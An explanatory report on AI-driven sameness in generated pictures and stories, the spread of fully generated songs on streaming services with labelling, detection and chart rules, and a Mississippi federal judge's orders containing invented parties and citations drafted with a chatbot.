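p′ = 0.9p + r(1 − p)

In the long run, the share of pictures containing a feature settles at r ÷ (0.1 + r), whatever the starting prompt contained. A tall window with r = 0.3 would end up in three quarters of the pictures, even if the first picture had none.

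| Round | Unusual detail, present at the start | Common motif, absent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.75 |

The calculation uses invented probabilities and treats each detail as independent. In real pictures, a red curtain probably makes a gold chandelier more likely, which would help explain why whole scenes recur.

Some evidence suggests that subjects differ in this way. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports loops that began with photographs of six subjects. From the tenth round on, toilets appeared in fewer than 40% of the pictures. Fire hydrants also became less common, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), which used similar loops to study systems including GPT-4o, attributes the changes to a preference for strongly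 associated concepts, both in describing a picture and in drawing one.

Hintze and colleagues suspect that the particular scenes come from training data full of stock and tourist photographs. They did not vary the training data, so this remains a hypothesis. They also point out that when people pass stories or drawings along a chain, the content drifts towards what those people already expect. Convergence is not unique to machines, then, although people in such chains converge on different things.

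### Sameness without a loop

A single request can be enough to produce a stock picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney returned nearly the same picture, a woman with a bird in place of a hat, for dissimilar prompts that it did not recognise. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a newer model, GPT-Image-2, repeatedly drew rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". Other models drew the same ideas differently, so these clichés are not inevitable.

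Earlier research on writing found a similar pattern. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those of unassisted writers, but the stories were also more alike. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, review later work, including an experiment in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. People working without AI came up with entirely distinct ideas, whereas 94% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

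None of the nine could have noticed the coincidence from their own work. In another study in the same review, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that did not use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole were more alike. Someone who asks a system for ten song titles may get ten different ones and not know that thousands of other people have received the same list.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, compared people and AI in a chain that resembles a writers' room. One participant planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains consisted entirely of people, and others entirely of separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories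 0.19. But readers rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 on a seven-point scale against 4.35 for the human stories.

The AI stories in these chains were already alike in the first draft. Revision raised their diversity slightly, by 0.024, although the measure may partly reflect new wording for the same plots. In two of the AI chains, a researcher treated a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. According to another language model's classification, the AI revisers mostly paraphrased and elaborated, while people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. The loss of detail in Hintze's loop therefore cannot explain all the sameness in AI output, some of which arises because many people use the same model.

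In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), repetition reduced variety when AI worked without people. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a story from their neighbours in a network, rewrote it and passed it on. Every network began with the same story about a man named John whose cat was playing with his missing key. GPT-4o soon dropped John and the key, which made the AI-only network the most varied at first. But it then kept returning to cosmic themes, and the network's diversity fell by 0.034. Diversity rose by 0.098 in networks that were half human and half AI, and these ended with the most varied stories. People kept John and the key while GPT-4o added new material, and the researchers think this combination produced the variety.

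### How far the loop resembles real work

The loop had no goal beyond producing another description and another picture, whereas an illustrator who needed a prime minister would have objected as soon as the library appeared. LLaVA did not judge anything, although Hintze and colleagues write of AI systems that "judge their own creative outputs". The researchers asked it for a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which may itself have favoured stormy skies and ornate rooms. They did not ask it to preserve what mattered in the picture or tell it that another program would redraw the scene.

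Most people also stop long before 100 rounds. In the toy calculation, an unusual detail still has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds. Even Botto's newer method usually stops by the tenth picture.

The models are also old. Stable Diffusion XL came out in 2023, and newer systems follow detailed instructions much better. A higher survival rate would make the loss much slower. At 0.99 per round, a detail has a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-Image-2 suggest that newer systems still favour familiar associations, but they do not show that a current pair of models would end up with the same 12 scenes.

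Ahmed Elgammal, who helped to build AICAN, defends the experiment in Elgammal (2026), *‘Visual elevator music’*. He grants that most people do not ask a system to describe and redraw its own pictures endlessly, but he considers the loop a useful diagnostic because it reveals what such systems preserve when nobody intervenes. That use is fair, but he also argues that the pull towards the average persists even when people write the prompts and choose the results, and that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The loop cannot support either claim because it included no people and no culture, though the writing experiments give some support to the first.

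Youngblood and colleagues cite an estimate that books written with AI assistance grew from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025. Average quality fell, but there were so many more books that the number of moderately good ones rose, and readers' estimated benefit beyond the price they paid increased by about 7%. These estimates don't measure how varied the books are.

In the experiment, only the researchers had agreed to the delegation, and nobody depended on the pictures. A company that used such a loop to fill a website would have customers and would be responsible for leaving the loop unattended. Its reviewers might struggle to find the fault, because a picture of a lighthouse can be good in itself. They would have to compare the picture with the original request to see that it did not show what was asked for, and with the company's other pictures to see that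 it was unoriginal.

### What a human selector adds

A person who chooses among results can keep the ones that serve her purpose. Suppose she sees four new pictures in each round, and each keeps the unusual detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If she always picks one that has it, the detail survives a round with probability 1 − 0.1⁴, or 0.9999, and survives 100 rounds with probability of about 0.99. Choosing helps only if the detail is lost when the pictures are drawn. If the description has already left out the documents, all four pictures will probably lack them, and she will have to write them back into the prompt.

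The closest measurement of human selection comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. A user picked a favourite from a set of abstract images, the software produced mutated copies, and the user picked again. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the system and had AI models choose the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). On a measure of how widely the pictures varied, the original human collection scored 0.681, the standard AI collection 0.614, and a collection made by random choices 0.612. The AI models often returned to the same favourites. Giving them 1,000 different personality descriptions raised the score to 0.665, but also filled 10 to 20% of the collection with noisy, uninterpretable patterns.

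So people seem to have added variety that the AI selectors did not, but the comparison is imperfect. The human collection is a historical record of what many volunteers did, not one arm of a controlled trial. The pictures also came from small evolving networks, which were not trained on pictures and so had no learned tendency to produce lighthouses.

Human choice can also narrow the results. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a site where users remix one another's generated images. Users tended to remix simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular results. The chains drifted towards recurring themes, but users' choices may not explain the whole effect, because the generator made some images easier to reach than others.

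Li and colleagues also tested which single human role has the most effect in an otherwise automated chain. When a person planned the story, diversity rose and creativity ratings stayed at the AI level. When people revised, diversity also rose but the ratings fell. Human writing or reviewing raised diversity much less. The reviewers read the drafts and gave advice that an AI model carried out, so they could comment on a story but not choose a different one.

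None of these experiments compared a loop like Hintze's with and without a human selector. Shiiku's participants both chose and rewrote stories, so the effect of choosing cannot be separated from that of rewriting. A direct test would compare a loop in which people choose among the pictures, one in which a different group edits the descriptions, and one that runs without people.

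## Fully generated songs on streaming services and charts

Fully generated songs have reached millions of people, many of whom probably did not know what they were hearing. In June 2025 an unknown band called The Velvet Sundown released two albums of folk rock on Spotify, and within weeks it had a million monthly listeners. Its Spotify page named a singer, Gabe Farrow, and a guitarist, Lennie West, as The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025) recounts, but the musicians did not exist. The page also quoted praise from the music magazine Billboard, but *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) identifies the quotation as fabricated.

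Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* reports that Reddit users became suspicious of the band after Spotify's software put its songs in their personalized Discover Weekly playlists. On 1 July, an account on X claimed to represent the band and denied any use of AI. Around the same time, a hoaxer using the name Andrew Frelon fooled Rolling Stone by posing as the band's spokesman. The people behind the project then confirmed that it was "synthetic", on 3 July according to Berklee and on 5 July according to SAN's *The Velvet Sundown band admits they're AI after weeks of speculation*. By then, listeners had been given a false biography for about four weeks. The Spotify page now mentions AI, but 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* found no biography of the band on the streaming service Tidal in June 2026.

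In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song by Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Spotify listed Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025), but nobody was credited as the singer. The Daily Wire's *AI-Generated Hit Reaches No. 1 On Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales Chart* reported that the act's Instagram account showed a man in a cowboy hat and had the biography "Music for the fighters and the dreamers". By June 2026, the act's Tidal biography described the music as AI-generated.

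The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy. The trade blog AI Musicpreneur estimated that reaching first place took roughly 3,000. The act's 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify are better evidence of an audience, if they were real people rather than bots.

### How many songs, and how many listeners

The longest series of figures comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own detector since January 2025. At that time it was receiving about 10,000 fully generated tracks a day.

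| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over half on peak days |
| November 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over half |

Deezer's daily count of fully generated songs barely changed between June and November 2026. The figures don't show whether growth has slowed or the detector is missing songs from newer generators. Other services report similar proportions. Tidal, which uses a different detector, classed 43% of its new tracks over 90 days as fully generated, and Apple Music puts its share at over a third.

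People listen to very little of this music. Fully generated tracks account for 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. If the full 85% were fraudulent, genuine streams of these tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. On Tidal, 96% of the tracks tagged as generated had no plays in three months.

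Fraud helps to explain why anyone uploads songs that nobody wants to hear. McEvoy (2025) explains in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* that fraudsters used to upload a few songs and have bots play them millions of times, which was easy to spot. With a generator, they can upload thousands of songs and have bots play each one a few thousand times, so that no single song looks suspicious. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, did this with about 10,000 bot accounts. A court sentenced him to 18 months in jail and ordered him to forfeit just over $8 million, according to Cross in *The backlash against AI-generated music is picking up speed. Good*.

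### What listeners can hear, and what they want to know

In 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. The survey included a blind test in which participants had to tell fully generated tracks from human ones, and 97% failed, Clubic reports. News reports often say, based on this survey, that 97% of people cannot tell generated music from human music.

The meaning of such a figure depends on the pass mark. Suppose a test has three songs and a pass requires three right answers. Of people who guessed each time, 87.5% would fail, but so would 78% of people who could identify each song correctly 60% of the time. The result is good evidence that people can't sort songs reliably by ear, but it does not show that they hear no difference.

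The second survey, published in November 2026, again covered 9,000 people in eight countries, of whom 6,672 used music streaming services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended a fully generated track. About 60% thought such tracks should stay out of the main charts. Opinion was less negative about AI as a tool, with 45% finding it acceptable for a favourite artist to use it in producing, mixing or mastering a track, so wanting a label on assisted music does not necessarily mean objecting to it.

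The same release reports that 74% of streaming users in the survey thought their playlists contained no fully generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one such track in their libraries. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their own playlists, because 74% and 57% add up to 31 points more than 100%. The groups may not be alike, since people who move to Deezer could have different tastes or larger libraries than most. Someone who has saved thousands of tracks also needs only one generated track to be counted in the 57%.

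Deezer commissioned both surveys, and it has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026, so it profits if people want generated music identified. The research company Luminate found a similar but weaker dislike. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that in Luminate's surveys, people uncomfortable with AI in music outnumbered those comfortable with it by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and by 20 in November, while about a third were indifferent.

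### Labels, filters and bans

Streaming services and chart compilers responded in different ways during 2026.

| Service or chart | What it does with generated songs | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Labels them if the supplier declares them | AI made a "material portion"; the supplier decides what counts |
| YouTube Music | Labels them on the player page | AI was the primary means of making the track |
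| Spotify | Labels AI "personas" and hides them from algorithmic playlists; shows AI use in song credits if the artist declares it | Whether the artist profile mainly represents an AI persona |
| Deezer | Labels them and hides them from recommendations; withholds payment for fraudulent streams; deletes tracks used for fraud and some that nobody plays | Fully generated tracks only |
| Tidal | Labelled them and stopped payment from mid-2026; excludes them from 9 December 2026 | Fully generated tracks only |
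| Australia's ARIA charts | Exclude them from the chart of 31 August 2026 onwards | The recording must be "substantially human made" |
| Record companies' joint proposal | Would exclude them from official charts | "Substantially human made", with authorised AI tools |

Deezer also planned a filter for December 2026 that would let listeners remove fully generated songs from their search results. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that the filter would not remove AI-assisted songs, partly because they are harder to detect (The Straits Times, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*).

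Apple relies on record labels and distributors to declare any use of AI. AI Productivity's *Apple Music Launches Mandatory AI Transparency Tags for New Content* (2026) points out that these companies may have financial reasons not to do so. Spotify's test applies to the artist rather than the song, so an established human singer could release a fully generated track without an AI label by not declaring it.

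Under its June policy, Tidal let generated songs stay on the service but paid nothing for them. Engadget's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026) reports that in November the company concluded this had not reduced uploads enough, and announced that it would remove about 29 million tracks and reject 80,000 to 85,000 more each day. Bandcamp, an online music shop, had already banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, a broader rule than Tidal's.

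The chart rules depend on definitions that music industry bodies announced on 10 July 2026. Under this voluntary standard, "AI-generated" covers recordings made entirely by AI and also those in which AI produced the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. "AI-assisted" covers recordings that people mostly made, with AI supplying some elements. Nineteen days later, eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed six conditions for entry to official charts. A recording would have to

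- use only lawful and authorised AI services,
- be substantially human made,
- raise no concern about manipulated streams,
- comply with copyright and personality rights,
- respect the generator's own terms of use, and
- carry a suitable label for listeners.

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) soon adopted a version of these rules, while a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with generated vocals and drums was in its 16th week in the top 20. ARIA requires that humans "wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) gives ARIA's example that a generated lead vocal disqualifies a song, but generated backing vocals behind a human singer may not.

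The Madonna cover shows how much the definitions differ. If AI sang its lead vocal, it is "AI-generated" under the industry standard and can't enter the Australian chart. But people wrote the original song and a human producer made the new version, so a service that removes only fully generated music could reasonably keep it.

Honest labelling can also hurt the artist. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that an "AI-Generated" tag automatically disqualifies a track from the charts. Artists and their record labels apply the tag themselves, so anyone who lies keeps their chart place unless a detector or a rival exposes the lie.

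Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Listeners will not see or hear the mark, so it helps them only if the streaming service checks for it and displays a label. The Act also requires people who publish deep fakes to disclose them, but a deep fake has to resemble a real person, object, place or event. A copy of Madonna's voice could therefore qualify, but an invented singer like Gabe Farrow probably would not.

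### How often detectors are wrong

Deezer's detector searches the audio file for traces that generators leave and that people generally can't hear. The company claims that it misses about 2 generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. At 90,000 generated tracks a day, it would miss

0.002 × 90,000 = 180 tracks a day,

or about 66,000 a year. Human uploads must be below 90,000 a day, since generated tracks are more than half of the total. The detector would therefore wrongly flag fewer than nine human tracks a day, or about 3,300 a year at most.

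These rates come from Deezer itself. The company has admitted that altered audio and unfamiliar generators can defeat its detector, according to TechRadar's *YouTube Music adds AI labels to warn you about slop*. Fraudsters have an incentive to try both, so the real number of misses could be well above 180.

Tidal's detector comes from the French company Ircam Amplify, which claims 99% accuracy and less than 1% false positives. If the 80,000 to 85,000 tracks Tidal rejects each day are 43% of its uploads, about 110,000 others arrive daily. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them. The true rate may be far lower, but "less than 1%" is a much weaker claim than Deezer's. Errors at Tidal also do more damage, because Tidal rejects a wrongly flagged song, while Deezer gives it a misleading label and stops recommending it.

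Both Tidal and ARIA let artists appeal. A Tidal spokesperson acknowledged that the service could flag legitimate tracks by mistake but said that most challenged decisions had survived review, according to ChannelNews' *Tidal Cracks Down On AI Music With 27 Million Tracks Facing Removal*. That claim covers only decisions that artists noticed and challenged. ARIA accepts evidence that people made a recording, which might include session files or early takes. Its published rules also allow it to change past chart positions and ask for the return of a number one award (ARIA, 2026).

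### Did anyone deceive the listeners?

The Velvet Sundown's invented members and Billboard quotation are hard to defend. It is harder to judge a producer who makes no false claims but doesn't disclose that a song is generated. Listeners already accept some undisclosed practices, including pitch correction and the use of uncredited session players. But when they hear a song about someone's troubles, they ordinarily assume that a person is singing. A producer who knows this and adds photographs of a man in a cowboy hat is relying on that mistaken assumption, even if everything the producer writes is true.

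Some listeners feel wronged when they learn that a song was generated. Dave Lee, a columnist at Bloomberg, called finding one in his Spotify playlist "a deeply violating experience" (*The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*). His colleagues disagreed about whether a song's origin matters if people enjoy it. Lanternier says that people on Deezer replay generated songs they like as they would any others, but become less attached to the artists. He gives no figures, but if he is right, part of what people value in a song depends on who they believe made it.

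The main reply is that listeners should be free to choose. Tidal itself said in June 2026 that listeners should have "the autonomy to choose the type of content they consume". This is a strong argument against banning generated songs but a poor one against labelling them, since listeners can't choose between two kinds of song without knowing which is which. A filter like Deezer's serves both listeners who want generated songs and those who don't.

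Tidal said in November that the volume of generated music buries the musicians its subscribers want to discover. Yet 4% of the 27 million flagged tracks, or about a million, had at least one recent play. Bots may account for many of those plays, but some of the songs Tidal is removing presumably have listeners who like them. A chart ban is less restrictive, because everyone can still play the song.

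### The musicians in the training data

Music generators learn from recordings that people made. Cross objects that nobody asked these musicians for permission or paid them, and calls the result theft of the hours they spent practising. The illustrators and photographers whose pictures trained Botto's image generators could make the same complaint.

The objection to training song generators on recordings without permission is strongest where the generated songs compete with the musicians whose recordings were used. A common reply is that human musicians also learn from other people's records without permission, which is a fair comparison as far as style goes. But a human musician can't release songs nearly as fast as a generator can, and the company that sells the generator makes money from copies of the recordings themselves.

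Some AI-generated songs compete directly with the artists they imitate. The singer SZA complained of hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only recently become famous and who "can't even collect the streams". BGR's *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of impersonating an artist.

The three largest record companies sued Suno and Udio, the best-known song generators, in 2024. Warner has since settled with both, and Universal has licensed its music to Udio but is still suing Suno. Sony has no agreement with either. A group of independent artists has also sued Suno.

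Licences solve only part of the consent problem. A record company often owns the recordings and can license them without asking the singer, so "authorised" in the chart proposal may mean only that the owner agreed. Some of the new agreements come much closer to consent, because they let a generator use an artist's voice, likeness or style only if the artist opts in, and they promise payment to those who do. The companies behind the proposal also have an interest in it, since barring songs from unlicensed generators puts pressure on the generators' developers to buy licences from those companies.

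A licence also doesn't settle who should earn money from the finished song. Deezer pays for streams it considers genuine because, in Lanternier's view, a song that people choose to play has value to them. The payment goes to whoever holds the rights in the generated track, and musicians whose work was used in training get a share only if an agreement gives them one. Tidal acknowledged in June that people disagree about whether songs from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties, as Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports. Tidal's later ban makes no exception for these songs.

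### How much income musicians lose

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties in proportion to streams. An artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the pool, so every royalty-earning stream of a generated song reduces everyone else's share.

Suppose a service pays out 1 million dollars a month, and a musician has 1% of all streams of human-made songs. Without generated songs, she earns 10,000 dollars. If generated songs make up 3% of all streams and the service pays for every one, she earns 9,700. If the service discards 85% of the generated streams as fraudulent, she earns about 9,954. At the rates Deezer reports, detecting fraud therefore protects her income more than refusing to pay for genuine streams of generated songs.

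The example leaves out two possible losses. A generated song may replace hers in a playlist, and she would then lose streams as well as a share of the pool. Fake plays also distort the recommendations that might have led new listeners to her.

Estimates of the whole industry's losses to fraud vary. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that the loss was at least a billion dollars a year, with each percentage point of the market worth "a couple hundred million". That puts the loss at about 5% of the market, while generated songs attract only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer. Both figures could be right because fraudsters also use other recordings, but the billion dollars would then include losses that generated music didn't cause.

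### People who could not otherwise make a record

Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet in Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs, which she releases under the name Xania Monet. The act reached the Billboard charts and signed a record deal reportedly worth several million dollars. Generators let people like Jones make music without a trained voice, a band or money for a studio. Jones wrote the lyrics herself, so Cross's criticism that such tools only make "uncreative people feel creative" does not fit her.

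The rules treat her case inconsistently. A detector that analyses sound would probably class her songs as fully generated, because a machine made every sound in them. That label would be wrong about the words. The Australian charts would exclude her songs because the lead vocal is generated, even if she wrote the lyrics. She would lose the recognition of charting but could still release and sell her songs on most services. Tidal's ban would be more serious for her if Tidal relied on its detector to decide which songs to ban.

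By contrast, a trained singer can ask a chatbot for lyrics and a melody, perform them with a band, and release a recording that no audio detector will flag. Steve Canfield makes this objection in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). The July labelling standard expressly leaves out lyrics and composition "at this point", although Apple had introduced a tag for composition four months earlier. Canfield explains that they were left out because a generated performance leaves traces in the sound, but no test can tell a verse written by a model from one written by a person.

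ARIA's requirement that humans wrote the song partly addresses his point, but whether they did is just as hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, Sweden's national chart barred a song by the AI artist Jacub, which it judged to be mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song did not dispute how the recording was made, but replied that human songwriters and producers had guided the creative process. The chart's compilers could examine the recording but had no comparable way to check a claim about the writing.

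The collecting societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which pay royalties to songwriters in the United States and Canada, tell members not to register entirely AI-generated works but accept partly AI-generated ones. Jones could therefore register a song because she wrote its words, even though its recording would be barred from the Australian charts.

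## A federal judge's orders with invented facts

The parties to a lawsuit have to obey a court order, however the court wrote it. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order suspending a state law. The order named plaintiffs who had never sued, quoted phrases the law does not contain and cited statements from people who may not exist. A law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to help draft it. Wingate replaced the order within three days, but the replacement cited a nonexistent case. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out his later ruling and sent the lawsuit to another judge.

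### The order of July 2025

The Mississippi legislature passed House Bill 1193 in April 2025. It bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training, running diversity offices or covering a list of "divisive concepts" about race, sex and similar subjects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Schools that break the law can lose state money. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech.

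On 20 July Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which stops the state from enforcing a law for a short time while the court considers a longer suspension. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the main errors in it:

- The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It also named two defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education, whom nobody had sued in those roles.
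- It attributed four phrases to the law that the law does not contain: "critical race theory", "institutional bias", "race or sex scapegoating" and "race or sex stereotyping".
- It stated that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law, but the record contained no evidence of this.
- It cited declarations, or written statements of evidence, from four people who do not appear in the record.

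These inventions are plausible, as hallucinations tend to be. A library association and a Black student union might well sue over such a law, and two of the false quotations closely match terms in President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training. The draft may therefore have described a typical law of this kind and its typical opponents rather than those in the Mississippi case. A reader who knew the subject but not the case file could easily have missed the errors.

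### The replacement, and the judge's explanation

The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The next day the court removed the order from the public docket, the official list of filings in a case, and replaced it with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The ruling also referred to cases that did not seem to exist, according to a 28 July Mississippi Today story quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025). The corrected order still cited one of these cases, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit.

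The state then asked the court to explain the errors and put the original order back on the docket. Its lawyers expected an appeal and argued that everyone was entitled to "a complete and accurate record", News From The States reports. Wingate refused on 1 August and called the errors "clerical". Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law until the court finishes the case or lifts the injunction. It incorporated the corrected restraining order by reference, so the invented case became part of the ruling that the state appealed.

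Wingate did not explain the errors until Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him about AI in October. In a letter to the federal courts' Administrative Office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He said someone had posted the resulting early draft before his chambers' usual review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight".

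He also defended removing the original order. He wrote that people without lawyers might otherwise have cited it in later cases, and that the docket showed the court had replaced it. His worry was reasonable, but the state had asked him to restore the order marked as superseded, so readers would have known not to rely on it. The docket note recorded the change but not the reason for it. The appeals judges later called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original as an exhibit.

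Wingate did not say in the letter whether he had read the draft before it appeared under his name. If he had, he missed errors that were apparent from the text. If he hadn't, the court suspended a state law in an order its judge had not read. His explanation that the draft was posted by mistake fits the second possibility better.

### Where a person could have caught the errors

| Point | Who could have caught the errors | What happened |
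|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The clerk, by comparing the draft with the complaint and the law | The invented material stayed in |
| Review in chambers | Other staff, with citation-checking software | Someone posted the draft before the review |
| Publication, 20 July 2025 | Wingate | The order took effect |
| The next two days | Lawyers on both sides | The state's lawyers reported errors |
| Replacement, 23 July | Wingate and his staff | They left *Cousins* in |
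| Newspaper report, 28 July | Anyone who looked up the cases it questioned | *Cousins* stayed in |
| Preliminary injunction, August | Wingate and his staff | They incorporated the corrected order without rechecking it adequately |
| Letter to the Administrative Office, 21 October | Wingate | He described new checks, but the corrected order still cited *Cousins* |
| Oral argument, 31 August 2026 | The appeals judges and the lawyers | *Cousins* came to light in court |

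The review in chambers was supposed to have several levels, but one mistake bypassed all of them. Suppose that a court has three checks and that each catches 80% of invented citations, independently of the others. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, would get through. Now suppose that one draft in 100 goes out by accident without any check. The share that gets through becomes

0.99 × 0.008 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8%, more than twice as many. A fourth check would reduce this only to about 1.2%, whereas preventing the accidental postings would bring it back to 0.8%. The percentages are invented, but they show why adding reviewers does little about a draft that never reaches them.

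Wingate's main remedy was another reviewer. A second clerk now has to check every draft before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printouts would have exposed *Cousins*, since there would have been nothing to print. They may also help to prevent accidental postings, because a draft without them looks unfinished. But most of the errors in the first order were not citations. To find an invented plaintiff or declaration, the second clerk has to read the draft against the case file, and to find a false quotation, against the law itself. (The chambers' citation checker also uses AI, but Wingate wrote that his clerks verify its work.)

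The later checks failed for a different reason. After the state complained, the court corrected the order but evidently did not verify everything that remained. Once a reviewer finds four invented declarations in a draft, they should assume that every other sentence is wrong until somebody confirms it. *Cousins* stayed in the corrected order for more than 13 months, although anyone in chambers who read the newspaper report could have looked it up in a few minutes.

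Only the state's lawyers acted quickly, and they had a strong motive because they had lost. The plaintiffs' lawyers surely knew who their own clients were, but the order favoured them. They did not oppose the state's request for a correction. The errors were caught in Mississippi because the losing side was a state government with a legal staff. A tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer may not know that she can look up the cases cited in the order against her.

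### What the appeals court decided

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, told the lawyers ten days before the hearing to be ready to discuss moving the case to another judge, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one of the three judges at the hearing asked whether they could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

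On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, No. 25-60496, the panel vacated (cancelled) the preliminary injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, and others call the ruling unanimous, which is true of the outcome, but only Smith and Engelhardt endorsed the harsh passages about Wingate.

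Much of the opinion is about the law on challenging a statute before the state has enforced it, although many news reports present the ruling as a punishment for using AI. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set a two-step test for people who want a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds. The court must first work out everything the law covers. It must then decide whether the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, and the challengers win only if they do. A law that wrongly silences a few professors but mostly governs the hiring of administrators would probably survive, although the professors could still challenge its use against them.

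Wingate did not make this comparison. According to Smith, he treated it as a formality that the plaintiffs met by naming books and programmes "arguably on the chopping block". He cited only two cases for his conclusion on free speech. On whether the law was too vague, he said that it might have "a mouthful of sharp teeth". PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026) also quotes Smith as writing that Wingate had got "the entire law of injunctive relief completely backwards".

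These are ordinary grounds for reversing a trial judge, though Smith stated them with unusual force. A judge who wrote every word without AI but skipped the *Moody* comparison would also have been at serious risk of having the injunction overturned. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, but it interpreted the law narrowly and said the plaintiffs were wrong to fear a ban on discussing Martin Luther King, Juneteenth or *Of Mice and Men*.

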